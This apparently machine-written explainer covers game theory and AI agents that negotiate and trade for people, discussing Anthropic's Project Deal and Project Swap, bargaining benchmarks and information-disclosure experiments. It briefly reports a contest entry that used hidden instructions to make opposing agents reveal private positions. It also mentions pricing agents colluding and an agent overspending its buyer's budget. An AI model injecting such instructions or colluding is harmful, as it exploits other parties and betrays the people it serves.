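# Cooperation, competition and central control in decisions made with advanced AI

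## Four ways of organising decisions with AI, and how to tell them apart

In an AI-mediated decision, an AI system advises, bargains, coordinates the parties or makes the choice. For example, a shopper might ask a chatbot what to offer for a used car, a firm might use software to set its prices, or a ministry might ask a model how a rival state will react to a threat. Many of the newer systems are large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text to produce text of their own, and can also send offers or place orders when connected to the right tools. How these systems affect people depends on both their ability and the arrangement in which they are used. Economists and computer scientists analyse such arrangements mainly with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

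### Adviser, delegate, coordinator

An AI system acting as an adviser proposes or criticises a move, and a person decides. A delegate makes and answers offers without waiting for approval, as software does when it trades on its owner's account. The delegate is called an agent, and the person or organisation it acts for is its principal. A coordinator suggests terms to all the parties or sets the rules under which they deal.

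*Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) compared three roles for the same AI model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, a fast model from 2025. In groups of three, 243 people played bargaining games, trading coloured chips whose value to each player was known only to that player. In one game, an adviser recommended each move. In another, a coach commented on the move the player had drafted. In a third, the player could hand the turn to a delegate but could not veto its move. Asked which version they would want again, 44% of players chose the adviser and 19% the delegate, but groups with access to the delegate did best. They captured about 8 percentage points more of the largest attainable surplus than groups without AI, while the adviser and the coach made almost no difference.

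That 8-point gain is suggestive at most, because it was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The time limit also favoured delegation. Players had 60 seconds a turn and the model used about ten of them, a delay that mattered more to players who then had to read and weigh advice than to those who delegated. Any real gain probably arose because players with an adviser often rewrote or ignored its suggestions and drifted back towards cautious, even swaps. People seem willing to accept smaller gains to keep the final say. Still, accepted trades that began with the adviser produced more joint surplus than trades players devised alone.

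Coordinators can settle disputes as well as make suggestions. Clifton (2020), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, imagines two countries that dispute a territory worth *d* to each. Each would lose *c* by fighting, and one country would win with probability *p*, so war is worth *pd* − *c* to that country and (1 − *p*)*d* − *c* to its rival. If both trust a simulator that reproduces those odds, they can let a random draw from it decide who gets the territory, and each avoids losing *c*. Such schemes are weakest in relying on the loser to honour the draw.

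### Cooperation, rivalry, control, and who knows what

In a cooperative arrangement, AI helps the parties to a decision find and achieve outcomes that each prefers to no agreement. In an adversarial arrangement, each party uses AI to gain at another's expense. Under centralised control, one authority uses AI to make or direct decisions that others would otherwise make. These labels describe the arrangement rather than the software, since the same model can draft either a fair compromise or a bluff.

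The boundaries between the four ways can be fine. In *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, Madmon and Tennenholtz describe a contract negotiation in which two parties first choose which AI agents to send. Each can pick a strong, costly model or a cheap one, and the second party can add a market-price tool that gives it more bargaining power. Without intervention, both pick the cheap model, the second party adds the tool, and each ends with 3.90. Both would do better with strong models and no tool (3.91 and 4.23), but neither has a reason to move there alone. If the platform hosting the negotiation bans the tool, both parties still choose cheap models, and their payoffs become 4.62 and 3.85. The sum rises from 7.80 to 8.47, which Madmon and Tennenholtz rightly count as an improvement in total welfare, but the second party loses 0.05 and would have voted against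 the ban. Central control is attractive because an authority can raise the total without everyone's consent, and people object to it for the same reason.

Information asymmetry, the fourth label, describes a situation in which one party knows something relevant that another does not. It can accompany any of the other three. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, use an old example from economics, the used car. The seller of a sound car would like to prove that it is sound, but the buyer cannot take the seller's word, so a sale that both want may never happen. Adversaries conceal information to gain an advantage over each other. Under central control, the centre may hold records that its subjects never see, while the subjects may know local facts that never reach the centre. Hammond and colleagues add that more capable AI will not remove the problem by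 default, because parties benefit from hiding information.

Four questions help to place a case:

1. Whose goals does the AI serve?
2. Who holds the final decision?
3. Who knows what?
4. Do total gains grow, or do they only move from one party to another, once outsiders count too?

Even if the AI agents have nearly the right goals, the other questions still matter. Conitzer (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, gives a game between two AI agents, each of which pursues very nearly the goal its designers intended. That small difference leaves the game with a single equilibrium, where neither agent can improve its own result by changing only its own behaviour. This equilibrium is the worst possible outcome for everybody. The answer to the question about total gains also depends on whose perspective is used. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), a research agenda for the field, distinguishes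 the perspective of an individual from that of a social planner, and an AI system that looks excellent to its owner can look useless or harmful to the planner.

### A bargain over one item

Suppose a seller can supply an item at a cost of 40 and a buyer values it at 80. These are their reservation prices, the lowest the seller would accept and the highest the buyer would pay. At a price of 45, the seller gains 5 and the buyer gains 35. At 75, the seller gains 35 and the buyer gains 5. Total gains, the sum of what all parties gain compared with no agreement, are 40 at any price between 40 and 80. The price only affects how the gains are divided.

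An AI adviser that helps the seller raise the price from 60 to 70 gains the seller 10 and costs the buyer 10. This is value capture, which means getting a larger share for oneself, and in this case the total gain stays the same. If the buyer then hires an equally good adviser and the price returns to 60, both sides are back where they started, except that each has paid an adviser's fee. AI raises total gains only if it saves a deal that would have failed or improves what the parties trade, for instance by finding a delivery date that is worth more to the buyer than it costs the seller.

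Deals fail mostly because people lack information. Suppose a seller who values an item at 40 can make one final offer, and believes the buyer is equally likely to value it at 80 or 50. Asking 50 guarantees a sale and a gain of 10. Asking 79 brings a gain of 39 half the time, or 19.5 on average, so a seller who cares only about profit asks 79. If the buyer's value is 50, they refuse, and a gain of 10 is lost. Hammond and colleagues trace bargaining failures to this trade-off between a better price and the risk of refusal. An AI system that revealed each buyer's value to the seller would prevent the lost sale. It would also let the seller charge every buyer nearly all that the item was worth to them, so total gains would grow but buyers would get almost none of them.

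### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

The bargain ended when the deal was signed, but often each party can still profit by breaking a deal. The standard model of that temptation is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In the notation of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), each player receives *R* (the reward) if both cooperate and *P* (the punishment) if both defect. If only one defects, the defector receives *T* (the temptation) and the cooperator receives *S* (the "sucker" payoff). The game is a prisoner's dilemma when *T* > *R* > *P* > *S*.

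The stag hunt looks similar but differs in one important respect. Two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. In *The Stag Hunt*, Skyrms (2001) assigns a value of 4 to a share of the stag, 3 to a hare, and 0 to waiting for the stag alone.

| A player's own payoff | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma: cooperate | *R* = 3 | *S* = 0 |
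| Prisoner's dilemma: defect | *T* = 5 | *P* = 1 |
| Stag hunt: cooperate (hunt stag) | 4 | 0 |
| Stag hunt: defect (hunt hare) | 3 | 3 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does, 5 rather than 3 if the other cooperates and 1 rather than 0 if the other defects. Two players who reason this way get 1 each when they could have had 3. In the stag hunt, nobody gains by deserting a partner who keeps hunting the stag, so mutual cooperation is stable once it exists, but it is hard to establish. A hunter who thinks the other is as likely to stay as to leave expects 2 from the stag and 3 from the hare, and so chooses the hare. With these payoffs, the stag is the better choice only if the chance that the partner will stay is above 75%.

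Clifton distinguishes the prisoner's dilemma from the stag hunt by greed (*T* − *R*) and fear (*P* − *S*). Both are positive in the prisoner's dilemma, but only fear is positive in the stag hunt. An AI system that gives each side good reason to trust the other may therefore be enough for cooperation in a stag hunt. It doesn't help in a prisoner's dilemma played once, because a player who knows the other will cooperate still does better by defecting.

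### When cooperation lasts

Repetition can sustain cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the players play repeatedly, and cheating in any round is detected with probability *q*. Both cooperate until cheating is detected, then both defect forever. Let *δ* (delta), a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a player gives to the next round relative to the present one. It can represent patience or the probability that there will be a next round.

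A player who always cooperates averages *R* per round. A player who cheats once gets *T* now. With probability 1 − *q* nobody notices and the player goes back to earning *R*; with probability *q* every later round pays *P*. In the average, the present round has weight 1 − *δ* and the whole future has weight *δ*, so cheating is worth (1 − *δ*)*T* + *δ*[(1 − *q*)*R* + *qP*]. Cooperation holds if that is no more than *R*, which rearranges to

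*δq*(*R* − *P*) ≥ (1 − *δ*)(*T* − *R*).

The left side is the expected future loss from cheating, and the right side is the immediate gain. With *T* = 5, *R* = 3 and *P* = 1, cooperation requires a *δ* of at least 0.5 if cheating is always detected (*q* = 1), and at least 0.8 if it is detected only a quarter of the time (*q* = 0.25). Verification, meaning any way for one party to check that another is keeping an agreement, raises *q*, so better verification lets less patient parties cooperate.

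*The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025) gives a computer-checked proof that this condition is exact for the arrangement described. However, that arrangement has no false alarms, no outside penalties such as fines, and no forgiveness. Dasdan also points out that nobody has measured *δ* or the detection probability for working hours or AI governance, the cases he cares about, so the formula is a better guide to what helps an agreement survive than to whether a given one will.

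Cooperation also depends on the players not knowing which round is the last. If both know, they will defect in that round, since no later round remains in which to punish them. That makes the round before it effectively the last, and so on back to the start, an argument the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out in full. Even when the last round is unknown, cooperation is possible but not guaranteed. Skyrms shows that repetition turns a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, in which each player should cooperate if the other will and defect if not, so the choice depends on trust. With the payoffs above, certain detection, and a 60% chance of another round each time, two players who cooperate until cheated can expect a total of 7.5 each, while a permanent defector who meets one of them can expect 6.5. Two permanent defectors can expect 2.5 each, but a player who cooperates until cheated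 can expect only 1.5 against a permanent defector.

### How groups of AI systems fail

Hammond and colleagues, writing for the Cooperative AI Foundation, classify failures among interacting AI systems by the systems' goals and by whether people want them to cooperate.

Miscoordination is failure among agents that share a goal. In one experiment, researchers trained one model on American driving rules, under which cars pull to the right for an ambulance, and another on what they described as Indian rules, under which cars pull to the left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, while untrained versions failed in 2. These GPT-3.5-generation models are long out of date, but the point does not depend on their weakness, since each had learned its own rules properly.

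Hammond and colleagues use "conflict" to mean any outcome among agents with partly different goals in which at least one party could do better without another doing worse. Examples include mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma and a fishery that its users empty. The researchers expect miscoordination to fade as AI systems get better at communicating. They do not expect the same of conflict, because it stems from what the parties want, and greater ability may make it worse.

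Collusion differs from the others because the problem is that the agents cooperate successfully. The usual example is price-setting software that learns to keep prices high. Suppose two sellers can each supply any number of items at a cost of 40 each, and there are two buyers, one who values an item at 80 and one at 55. Competition drives the price down to about 40, so both buyers purchase, gaining about 40 and 15, and the sellers gain almost nothing. If the sellers instead agree to charge just under 80, they make one sale and share a profit of about 40. Cooperation benefits the sellers, but the total gain to buyers and sellers falls from about 55 to 40 because the second buyer goes without. Nearly all of the remaining gain goes to the sellers instead of the first buyer.

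The same repeated-game condition applies to the sellers. Keeping to the agreement earns each of them 20 a round, undercutting the other slightly earns nearly 40 once, and a price war earns nothing. The thresholds are therefore the same as before, 0.5 with certain detection and 0.8 when one cheat in four is detected. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, modelled a self-policing cartel of this sort in a market with uncertain demand, where a low price may mean a cheating rival or just weak demand. Software that shows each seller quickly and accurately what its rivals charge raises *q*, which makes the cartel easier to sustain, as inspectors do for an arms agreement.

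## AI agents that trade for people: Anthropic's two market experiments

Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, has run two experiments in which AI agents traded real belongings for its staff. Earlier research on bargaining between agents mostly used imaginary goods. In Anthropic's experiments, people took home what their agents had agreed to, so a bad trade could leave someone with an item they didn't want.

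### Project Deal

For Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees in the San Francisco office volunteered in December 2025 to have Claude buy and sell for them. Claude first interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. The answers became the agent's standing instructions. Each person had $100 to trade with. Afterwards, Anthropic gave them a gift card for that amount, plus what their agent had earned and minus what it had spent.

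The market ran for a week in Slack, a workplace messaging program. Software called on the agents in random order, and each could list an item, bid for someone else's or close a deal. Nobody could step in once trading began, and the agents agreed to prices without checking with their owners. One employee asked for an agent that talked like a cowboy down on his luck, and it haggled in character throughout.

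Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel, with the same people and the same goods. In two of them, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting an agent that ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. Participants exchanged real goods based on the results of only one version, an all-Opus market. They did not learn which version counted, or that the models differed, until they had filled in a survey about all four.

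In the market whose deals were honored, the agents made 186 deals from more than 500 listed items, worth just over $4,000 in total. One employee's agent bought a snowboard identical to one the employee already owned. Another, told to buy itself a present, chose 19 ping-pong balls.

### Prices and the number of deals

Everyone took part in both mixed markets with the same goods and instructions, so Anthropic could compare each person's results under Opus with their results under Haiku. Opus users completed an estimated 2.07 more deals than Haiku users.

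Opus agents also got better prices. For the 161 items that sold in at least two of the four markets, Anthropic estimated how the price of the same item changed with the model on each side. An Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences are substantial because the median price was $12. In the most striking case, a Haiku agent sold a broken folding bike for $38 and an Opus agent sold it to the same buyer for $65. Anthropic concedes that the estimates may be somewhat high, because people were assigned models at random but not trading partners. Opus agents may also have been better at finding keen buyers.

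The price effects are value capture, since the buyer pays the extra $2.68 that an Opus seller gets. If both sides switch from Haiku to Opus, the two effects almost cancel and the price rises by 23 cents.

The extra deals are more promising, since they may add to total gains. Two more is also a lot, because 186 deals among 69 people comes to about five each, counting both buyer and seller. But the estimate comes from markets where Opus and Haiku agents competed, so Opus users may have gained some deals that Haiku users lost. For example, if an Opus agent and a Haiku agent are each selling a desk lamp and there is only one buyer, only one lamp is sold, whichever agent reaches the buyer first.

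A better test of total gains would compare the number of deals in all-Opus and mixed markets. The four markets produced 782 deals, an average of about 196 each, and the all-Opus market that counted was slightly below that average. One market is weak evidence, but it gives no sign that giving everyone better agents increases trade. More deals also wouldn't necessarily mean more gains, since some deals may create none. One participant ended up with two identical snowboards.

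### Did the people with Haiku notice?

Anthropic reports that people with the weaker model did not seem to notice their disadvantage. This finding is based on several survey questions, some of which are stronger evidence than others.

One question measured how fair each deal was, on a scale from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other). Deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06, almost exactly in the middle. An average near the middle doesn't rule out unfair deals, though. If one end of the scale stood for the buyer and the other for the seller, a Haiku agent that sold for too little and paid too much would have received scores on both sides of the middle, which would have cancelled out in the average.

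Participants also ranked the four bundles of purchases and sales that their agents had arranged. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked the Opus bundle higher and 11 the Haiku bundle. If people had no real preference, a split at least that uneven would turn up about a third of the time (*p* = 0.345). But the test was weak, because at least 20 of the 28 would have had to prefer Opus to pass the usual threshold for statistical significance. Even if 70% of all users preferred their Opus results, a sample this size would reach that threshold only about half the time. Participants rated individual deals made by Opus about 0.2 points higher on a seven-point satisfaction scale, but that difference was not significant either. The data are therefore compatible with a modest preference for Opus.

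The price disadvantage would have been easy to miss. At roughly $2.50 a deal and five deals a person, it comes to about $13, spread over second-hand goods that have no list price. The participants also had much more information than an ordinary customer who sees a single outcome, because the survey showed them the results of all four markets.

The volunteers worked for Anthropic, whose product was being tested, knew the people they were trading with and were spending money the company had given them. Only 52 of the 69 finished the survey. These limitations don't undermine the comparison between the models, because Anthropic assigned Haiku at random. But the dollar amounts may not carry over to other markets, and the volunteers' enthusiasm is even less likely to. When asked, 46% said they would pay for such a service, which seems a poor guide to what the public would say.

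### Project Swap

Anthropic's second experiment, *Project Swap* (2026), directly tested whether the agents understood the people they acted for. Employees in six offices each brought in a book to give away, chatted with Claude for five minutes about their reading tastes, and then sent an agent onto an open trading floor to find them a book they would like more. They also ranked ten books themselves, and Anthropic compared each person's ranking with the one their agent had inferred from the chat.

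The two rankings agreed on 61% of pairs. Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for such a short conversation, and that may be so, but guessing would average 50%. Ten books make 45 pairs, so a typical agent ordered 27 or 28 correctly, about five more than expected from guessing.

Suppose two agents agree to a swap because each predicts that the person it represents would prefer the other person's book, and each prediction has an independent 61% chance of being right. Both people would then gain in 37% of swaps, one would gain and the other lose in 48%, and both would lose in 15%. Real agents should do better if they trade mainly when a preference is clear. More skilful haggling would not help, because an agent that misjudges a person's taste would use that skill to get the wrong book.

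This fits Anthropic's main finding, that the agents traded well and the market fell short mostly because the agents knew too little about their owners. This information asymmetry is between an agent and the person it represents, and it also caused the duplicate snowboard in Project Deal. A longer interview, or permission to ask the owner a question in the middle of a trade, might well increase total gains more than a stronger model would.

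### How much instructions matter

Anthropic then reran each trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions, and found that the model affected an agent's negotiating results more than the instructions did. Project Deal had given a similar result. Some of its participants wanted a friendly agent, while one asked for an agent that would "negotiate hard and lowball at first". Sellers who asked for an aggressive agent got about $6 more per item, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. Once Anthropic allowed for that, the difference shrank to about $1, too little to distinguish from chance. Buyers who asked for an aggressive agent did not pay less.

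These null results are weak evidence that instructions had no effect. Aggressive instructions raised an item's chance of selling by an estimated 5.2 percentage points, close to the 6.6 points for having an Opus seller. Neither figure was statistically significant, but the estimate for instructions was far less certain (*p* = 0.43, against 0.057). People kept the same instructions in every market, so Anthropic had to compare different people selling different things.

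In other research, instructions mattered more. *Agentic Interactions* (2026) found that people vary considerably in "machine fluency", the ability to instruct an agent so that it pursues what they want. In an MIT contest described in *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), entrants from more than 40 countries wrote instructions for negotiating agents, which then negotiated with each other over 180,000 times. Warmer agents did better, according to MIT Sloan's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026) reports that opponents routinely walked away from an agent told to win at any cost to fairness, and that the overall winner reasoned step by step to prepare for each negotiation.

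The most likely explanation for the difference is that the contestants wrote whole strategies, while Anthropic's employees mostly told their agents what attitude to take. Telling a capable model how to prepare, when to concede and what to find out first seems to help more than telling it to be tough, which may add little to what it would do anyway. People who can write such strategies will have an advantage.

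### Fifteen thousand simulated negotiations

Neither of Anthropic's markets could measure gains exactly, because it is hard to know what a second-hand bike is worth to its buyer. In a simulation, the researchers set those values themselves. In the Yale-led study *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026), five models from 2025 bargained over goods from Craigslist and Amazon listings. Each model played both buyer and seller against every model, including itself, and each of the 25 pairings negotiated over the same 600 listings. Each agent was given its own reservation price but not the other side's. The seller posted an opening price, and the two then had up to ten rounds to agree.

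In 400 of the listings, the buyer valued the item at more than the seller's minimum, so a deal could benefit both. The table shows each model's results on these listings, averaged over its opponents. "Share of gains" is the share of the total gain that the model kept when it made a deal.

| Model | Share of gains as buyer | Deals closed as buyer | Share of gains as seller | Deals closed as seller |
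|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (OpenAI) | 47.2% | 98.0% | 77.0% | 95.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 44.9% | 96.7% | 72.6% | 91.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (DeepSeek) | 35.1% | about 94% | 49.6% | about 92% |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 34.1% | 94.0% | 57.7% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | 24.3% | 86.4% | 57.6% | 94.9% |

As in Project Deal, these figures can be used to separate new gains from transfers between buyers and sellers. If a seller replaces GPT-4.1 with o3, the seller's share of the available gains rises from 54.9% to 73.6%, counting failed negotiations as zero. The proportion of negotiations that end in a deal barely changes, from 95.2% to 95.6%, so nearly all of the seller's improvement comes from buyers. If a buyer replaces Gemini 2.5 Flash with o3, the buyer's share rises by about 25 points, from 21.0% to 46.3%, and the deal rate rises by about 12, from 86.4% to 98.0%. Assuming every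 negotiation is equally valuable, a little under half of the buyer's improvement is new and the rest comes from sellers. A better agent seems to increase total gains mainly when it replaces one that was bad at closing deals.

o3's method as a seller was to open very high and then come down. Its first price averaged about three times its minimum, where the other models asked for about twice theirs, and it then conceded faster than any of them. Buyers ended up paying according to how hard they resisted: o3 kept 88% of the gains against Gemini 2.5 Flash and 68% against a copy of itself. Bergemann and colleagues describe this as price discrimination, which means charging each buyer according to what that buyer is willing to pay. Gemini 2.5 Flash, as a buyer, conceded the fastest and also failed to reach a deal most often, so being accommodating got it neither a good price nor more purchases.

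In the other 200 listings, no price could benefit both sides, so the right result was no deal. The instructions forbade agents to accept a loss, but when o3 was the buyer, GPT-4.1 sold below its own minimum in 11.5% of these negotiations and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 9.5%. When o3 was also the seller, it never did so. If a seller whose cost is 40 sells at 30 to a buyer who values the item at 35, the buyer gains 5 and the seller loses 10, so the stronger bargainer has left the pair worse off overall.

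Newer models still differ in how well they bargain. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) had 18 models each run a simulated business for a year, which included haggling with suppliers. On average, Claude Opus 4.7 kept 81% of the available bargaining range, while Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model, kept 60%. Results varied about four times as much between models as between types of supplier. Almost every model reached agreement nearly every time, so the models again differed mostly in the prices they negotiated.

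A model's size is a poor predictor of how well it bargains. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) found that larger models did better within Google's Gemini series, but it found no such pattern across all the models it tested. Training can also change how a small model bargains. Bergemann and colleagues trained two small open models on transcripts of a stronger model negotiating with itself, which roughly doubled their share of the gains but made them close fewer deals. Further training by trial and error against GPT-4.1 reversed the drop in deals but lost some of the share. The trade-off arose because the scoring did not distinguish a sensible refusal from a foolish acceptance.

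### Negotiating with suppliers

Large companies already use such agents for binding contracts. PYMNTS reported in July 2026 that Walmart, the shipping company Maersk and the telecoms company Vodafone use AI negotiators on more supplier deals than a human team could handle. The report gives no figures for how the savings were divided, or whether there were any gains to divide. There is some reason for optimism about contracts so small that nobody used to negotiate them. A supplier short of cash might gladly accept a lower price in return for payment in ten days instead of sixty. An agent with time for every supplier could find that bargain, but it could also just ask each of them for 3% off.

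In simulations described in Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation*, weaker selling agents made up to 14% less profit than in negotiations between equally capable agents. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, warns that suppliers without ample resources could lose millions as Fortune 500 companies automate their purchasing. Using human negotiators instead may not help much, since *PieArena* (2026), which compared language models with people at an elite business school, found that the best models negotiated at the level of MBA students.

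Haggling also takes time. In simulated supply-chain bargaining, *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) found that agents reached agreement 98 to 99% of the time and realised about 95% of the possible gains. But they took about three rounds, where ideally rational bargainers would need one or two. After the study deducted a penalty for the delay, only about 66% of the gains were left. How far this applies to real contracts depends on how much value the parties lose with each round. Two programs that answer in seconds may lose almost nothing, but if a manager has to approve every counter-offer, losing a third of the gains is believable.

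### The four questions

In both of Anthropic's experiments, each agent served one person, and none served the market as a whole. Anthropic has not settled whether an agent should consider the other side's interests at all. Loupia (2026), in *Les agents IA négocient à votre place*, reports that the company has been consulting law firms on how they defend a client without crushing the opposing party. Professional rules bind the lawyers on both sides, but an AI company that restrained only its own agents might get its customers worse prices than a less scrupulous competitor would.

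The agents had full control over the final decision, which Anthropic says it would not recommend outside an experiment. In an example from Stanford HAI, a buyer wanted to spend $500 on an iPhone that typically costs $1,000, and the agent got a discount and bought it for $900. A spending limit built into the payment system would have stopped that purchase without requiring the buyer to approve every offer. Mistakes about what a buyer wants, such as buying a snowboard for someone who already has one, are harder to catch this way because the payment system has no record of what the buyer owns.

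People knew what they wanted but could not judge their agents, which had the bargaining skill but only a sketch of those wishes. Only Anthropic knew who had Haiku. A company selling agents commercially would be in the same position, and it could offer a cheap version whose users never find out how much they lose on each deal. Giving an agent more information about its owner is also risky, because an opponent could trick the agent into revealing it. PYMNTS reports that one successful entry in the MIT contest used hidden instructions to get opposing agents to reveal their private negotiating positions.

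The hardest question to answer is whether total gains grew. Switching from Haiku to Opus mostly moved money between colleagues. Using agents may have brought the larger benefit, since in one week they found takers for things that might otherwise have gone unused, and each owner only had to give a short interview. But Anthropic ran no market in which employees negotiated for themselves, so nobody knows how many of the 186 deals would have happened without agents.

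## What trading agents should know about each other: experiments on disclosure

An agent needs to know the most its owner would pay in order to buy well. If the seller's agent learns that figure, it can ask for nearly that much. Project Deal showed that AI agents can close deals with such knowledge, but it didn't show how much of it they should share. Anyone who runs a market for AI agents has to decide this, because the operator controls what each agent learns about the others.

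### When information helps and when it hurts

A person who decides alone and reasons correctly can't lose from free information, because they can always ignore it. Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, helped make this idea precise by working out when one source of information is at least as useful as another. But the argument assumes that nobody else reacts to the information. If a seller learns what a buyer would pay and asks a higher price, the buyer can't ignore that price.

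Hirshleifer (1971), in *The Private and Social Value of Information and the Reward to Inventive Activity*, considered people who trade goods whose future supply is uncertain and beyond their control. A trader who secretly learned the future supply could profit at the others' expense. But Hirshleifer concluded that the community as a whole should pay nothing for this information, since it would not add to the supply of anything. A group can even lose from such news. Suppose one farmer's crop thrives only in wet years and another's only in dry years. Before the season, they can protect themselves by agreeing to share whatever grows. If a perfect forecast arrives before they agree, the farmer who expects a good year has no reason to share. Forecasts are still valuable when people can act on them, for instance by planting a different crop.

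Secrecy can also prevent trades that would benefit both sides. In *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) studied a buyer and a seller who each know only what an item is worth to them, and either might value it more. They proved that no bargaining procedure can guarantee that every worthwhile trade happens if both sides take part voluntarily, each acts in its own interest, and no outsider subsidises the deal.

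For example, suppose the seller's cost and the buyer's value are each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. Both name a price at the same time, and they trade at the midpoint if the buyer's price is higher. In equilibrium, the seller asks for two-thirds of the cost plus 25, and the buyer offers two-thirds of the value plus 8.33. With a cost of 40 and a value of 80, they name 51.67 and 61.67 and trade at 56.67. If the buyer's value is only 60, the offer falls to 48.33, and they miss a deal worth 20. In general, they trade only if the value exceeds the cost by at least 25. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no other procedure does better on average in this example. This one captures about 84% of the possible gains, because the deals it misses are each worth less than 25.

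A broker who controls the only channel between buyer and seller would do more damage. To maximise profit, the broker allows a trade only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost by at least 50. That leaves half the possible gains, and the broker keeps half of what is left. A company whose AI agents stood between most buyers and sellers would have the same incentive to block trades.

These losses depend on the assumptions. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* (Garratt and Pycia) shows that two parties can trade efficiently if they are sufficiently risk-averse, and cites earlier work in which the losses shrink towards zero as the number of buyers and sellers grows. Simple rules can also do fairly well. *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* (McAfee, 2007) proves that a fixed price can secure at least half the possible gains when the median cost is below the median value. In the example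 above, a fixed price of 50 would capture 75% of the gains, and each party would reveal only whether they accept.

### Three markets and three levels of disclosure

Language models don't always play equilibrium strategies, so theory doesn't settle how they respond to more information. In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) tested ten models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI, ranging from GPT-5 mini to GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. In the main tests, every agent in a market ran on the same model and was told to maximise its own gain.

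The researchers tested agents in three settings. In resource trade, two agents each held plenty of one good and little of another, and had up to eight messages to agree on a swap. In bargaining, a buyer and a seller took turns proposing a price for one item, with a limit of two, four or six messages. In the double auction, three buyers and three sellers each submitted one price at the same time, without talking. Agents always knew their own costs or values, and the researchers varied what else the agents knew.

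| Setting | Least disclosure | Coarse disclosure | Full disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resource trade | Nothing more | Which good the other agent prefers | The other agent's exact values |
| Bargaining | Nothing more | That some price would benefit both | The exact cost and value |
| Double auction | Nothing more | The order of buyers by value and of sellers by cost | Every exact value and cost |

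The researchers measured realised performance, which is the score of the final outcome, where 100% is the best possible. They also measured candidate quality, which is the score of the best proposal that would have left neither side worse off, whether or not anyone accepted it. In the auction, candidate quality is the share of possible gains available from the buyers and sellers the auction matched. The realisation gap is candidate quality minus realised performance, or the value that agents found but did not secure.

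In resource trade and the auction, the score is the total gain as a share of the maximum. In bargaining, every deal over a given item yields the same total, so Erdogan and colleagues scored how evenly the price *p* divides it between a seller with cost *c* and a buyer with value *v*:

4(*v* − *p*)(*p* − *c*)/(*v* − *c*)².

If the seller's cost is 40 and the buyer's value is 80, a price of 60 scores 4 × 20 × 20/40² = 1, and a price of 75 scores 4 × 5 × 35/40², or about 0.44. No deal scores 0, but a deal at 79 scores only 0.10, so the score measures fairness as much as success in reaching a deal.

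### What full disclosure did

Moving from coarse to full disclosure helped some models and hurt others. The bargaining scores are for talks of up to six messages.

| Setting | Model | Coarse disclosure | Full disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resource trade | GPT-6 Sol | 97.7% | 90.8% |
| Resource trade | GPT-5.1 | 97.2% | 88.4% |
| Resource trade | Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.1% | 85.6% |
| Resource trade | GPT-6 Luna | 68.9% | 79.0% |
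| Bargaining | GPT-6 Sol | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Bargaining | GPT-5.1 | 0.77 | 0.57 |
| Bargaining | Grok 4.7 | 0.71 | 0.17 |
| Double auction | GPT-5.1 | 98.9% | 91.0% |
| Double auction | Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| Double auction | Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |

In resource trade, the two models in the table that gained from exact values were the ones that had done poorly with coarse information. GPT-6 Sol was already close to the maximum, so exact values could hardly improve its swaps, but it could use them to get a larger share.

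To see how that reduces the total, suppose one agent has spare wood and the other has spare stone. Each values a unit of what it lacks at 90 and a unit of what it has at 10. If they swap two units of wood for two of stone, each gains 160. If the first agent instead gets two units of stone for only one of wood, it gains 170 and the other gains 70, so the total falls from 320 to 240. An agent that knows only that the other prefers wood can't tell whether the other would accept this lopsided trade. If it knows the exact values, it can calculate that the other would still gain. In one market, two copies of Claude Sonnet 5 agreed on the even swap with coarse information and the lopsided one with full information, even though full information helped that model on average.

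Erdogan and colleagues counted how often an agent answered an offer with one that was better for itself but reduced the total gain. In markets that gave the second agent more opportunity to do this, GPT-6 Sol's average rose from 0.63 such counteroffers per negotiation to 1.50 with full information. The second agent's gain rose by 11.1% of the maximum total, and the first agent's fell by 22.5%. GPT-6 Luna also made more of these counteroffers with full information, but its total gains still rose.

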